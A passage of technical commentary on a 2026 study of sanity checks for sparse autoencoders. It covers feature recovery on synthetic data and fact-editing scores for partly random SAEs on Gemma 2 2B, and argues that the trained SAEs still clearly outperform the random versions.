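These tests assume that the dictionary's features correspond to something the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning such features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations well while missing most of the features that produced them.

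An experiment on a real model, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept all feature directions fixed at random values. The second instead fixed the random vectors that determine when features fire. The third could adjust its feature directions, but they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

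The test most similar to the fact swaps discussed earlier measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.72, and the version with limited adjustment scored 0.73. Fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62, and fixed firing patterns scored 0.63.

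Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That conclusion is sound, but their results don't show that random features work as well as learned ones. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first measure completely and pass the second completely. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.22 above that baseline, while the versions with fixed random parts scored only 0.07–0.13 above it.

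The version that matched the trained SAE could still learn a considerable amount, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to the model's China direction could therefore end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The test also trains a selection of features for each edit, and this selection may combine many imperfect features into a useful change.

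Imperfect feature directions could also make removing a single feature appear to have little effect. If a dictionary spreads the China direction over ten features, removing one may leave most of the information about China in place, even if the model has no backup mechanism. Repeating an ablation or swap with a partly random SAE would show how much the result depends on the learned features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, so their scores can't be carried over to attribution graphs built with transcoders.
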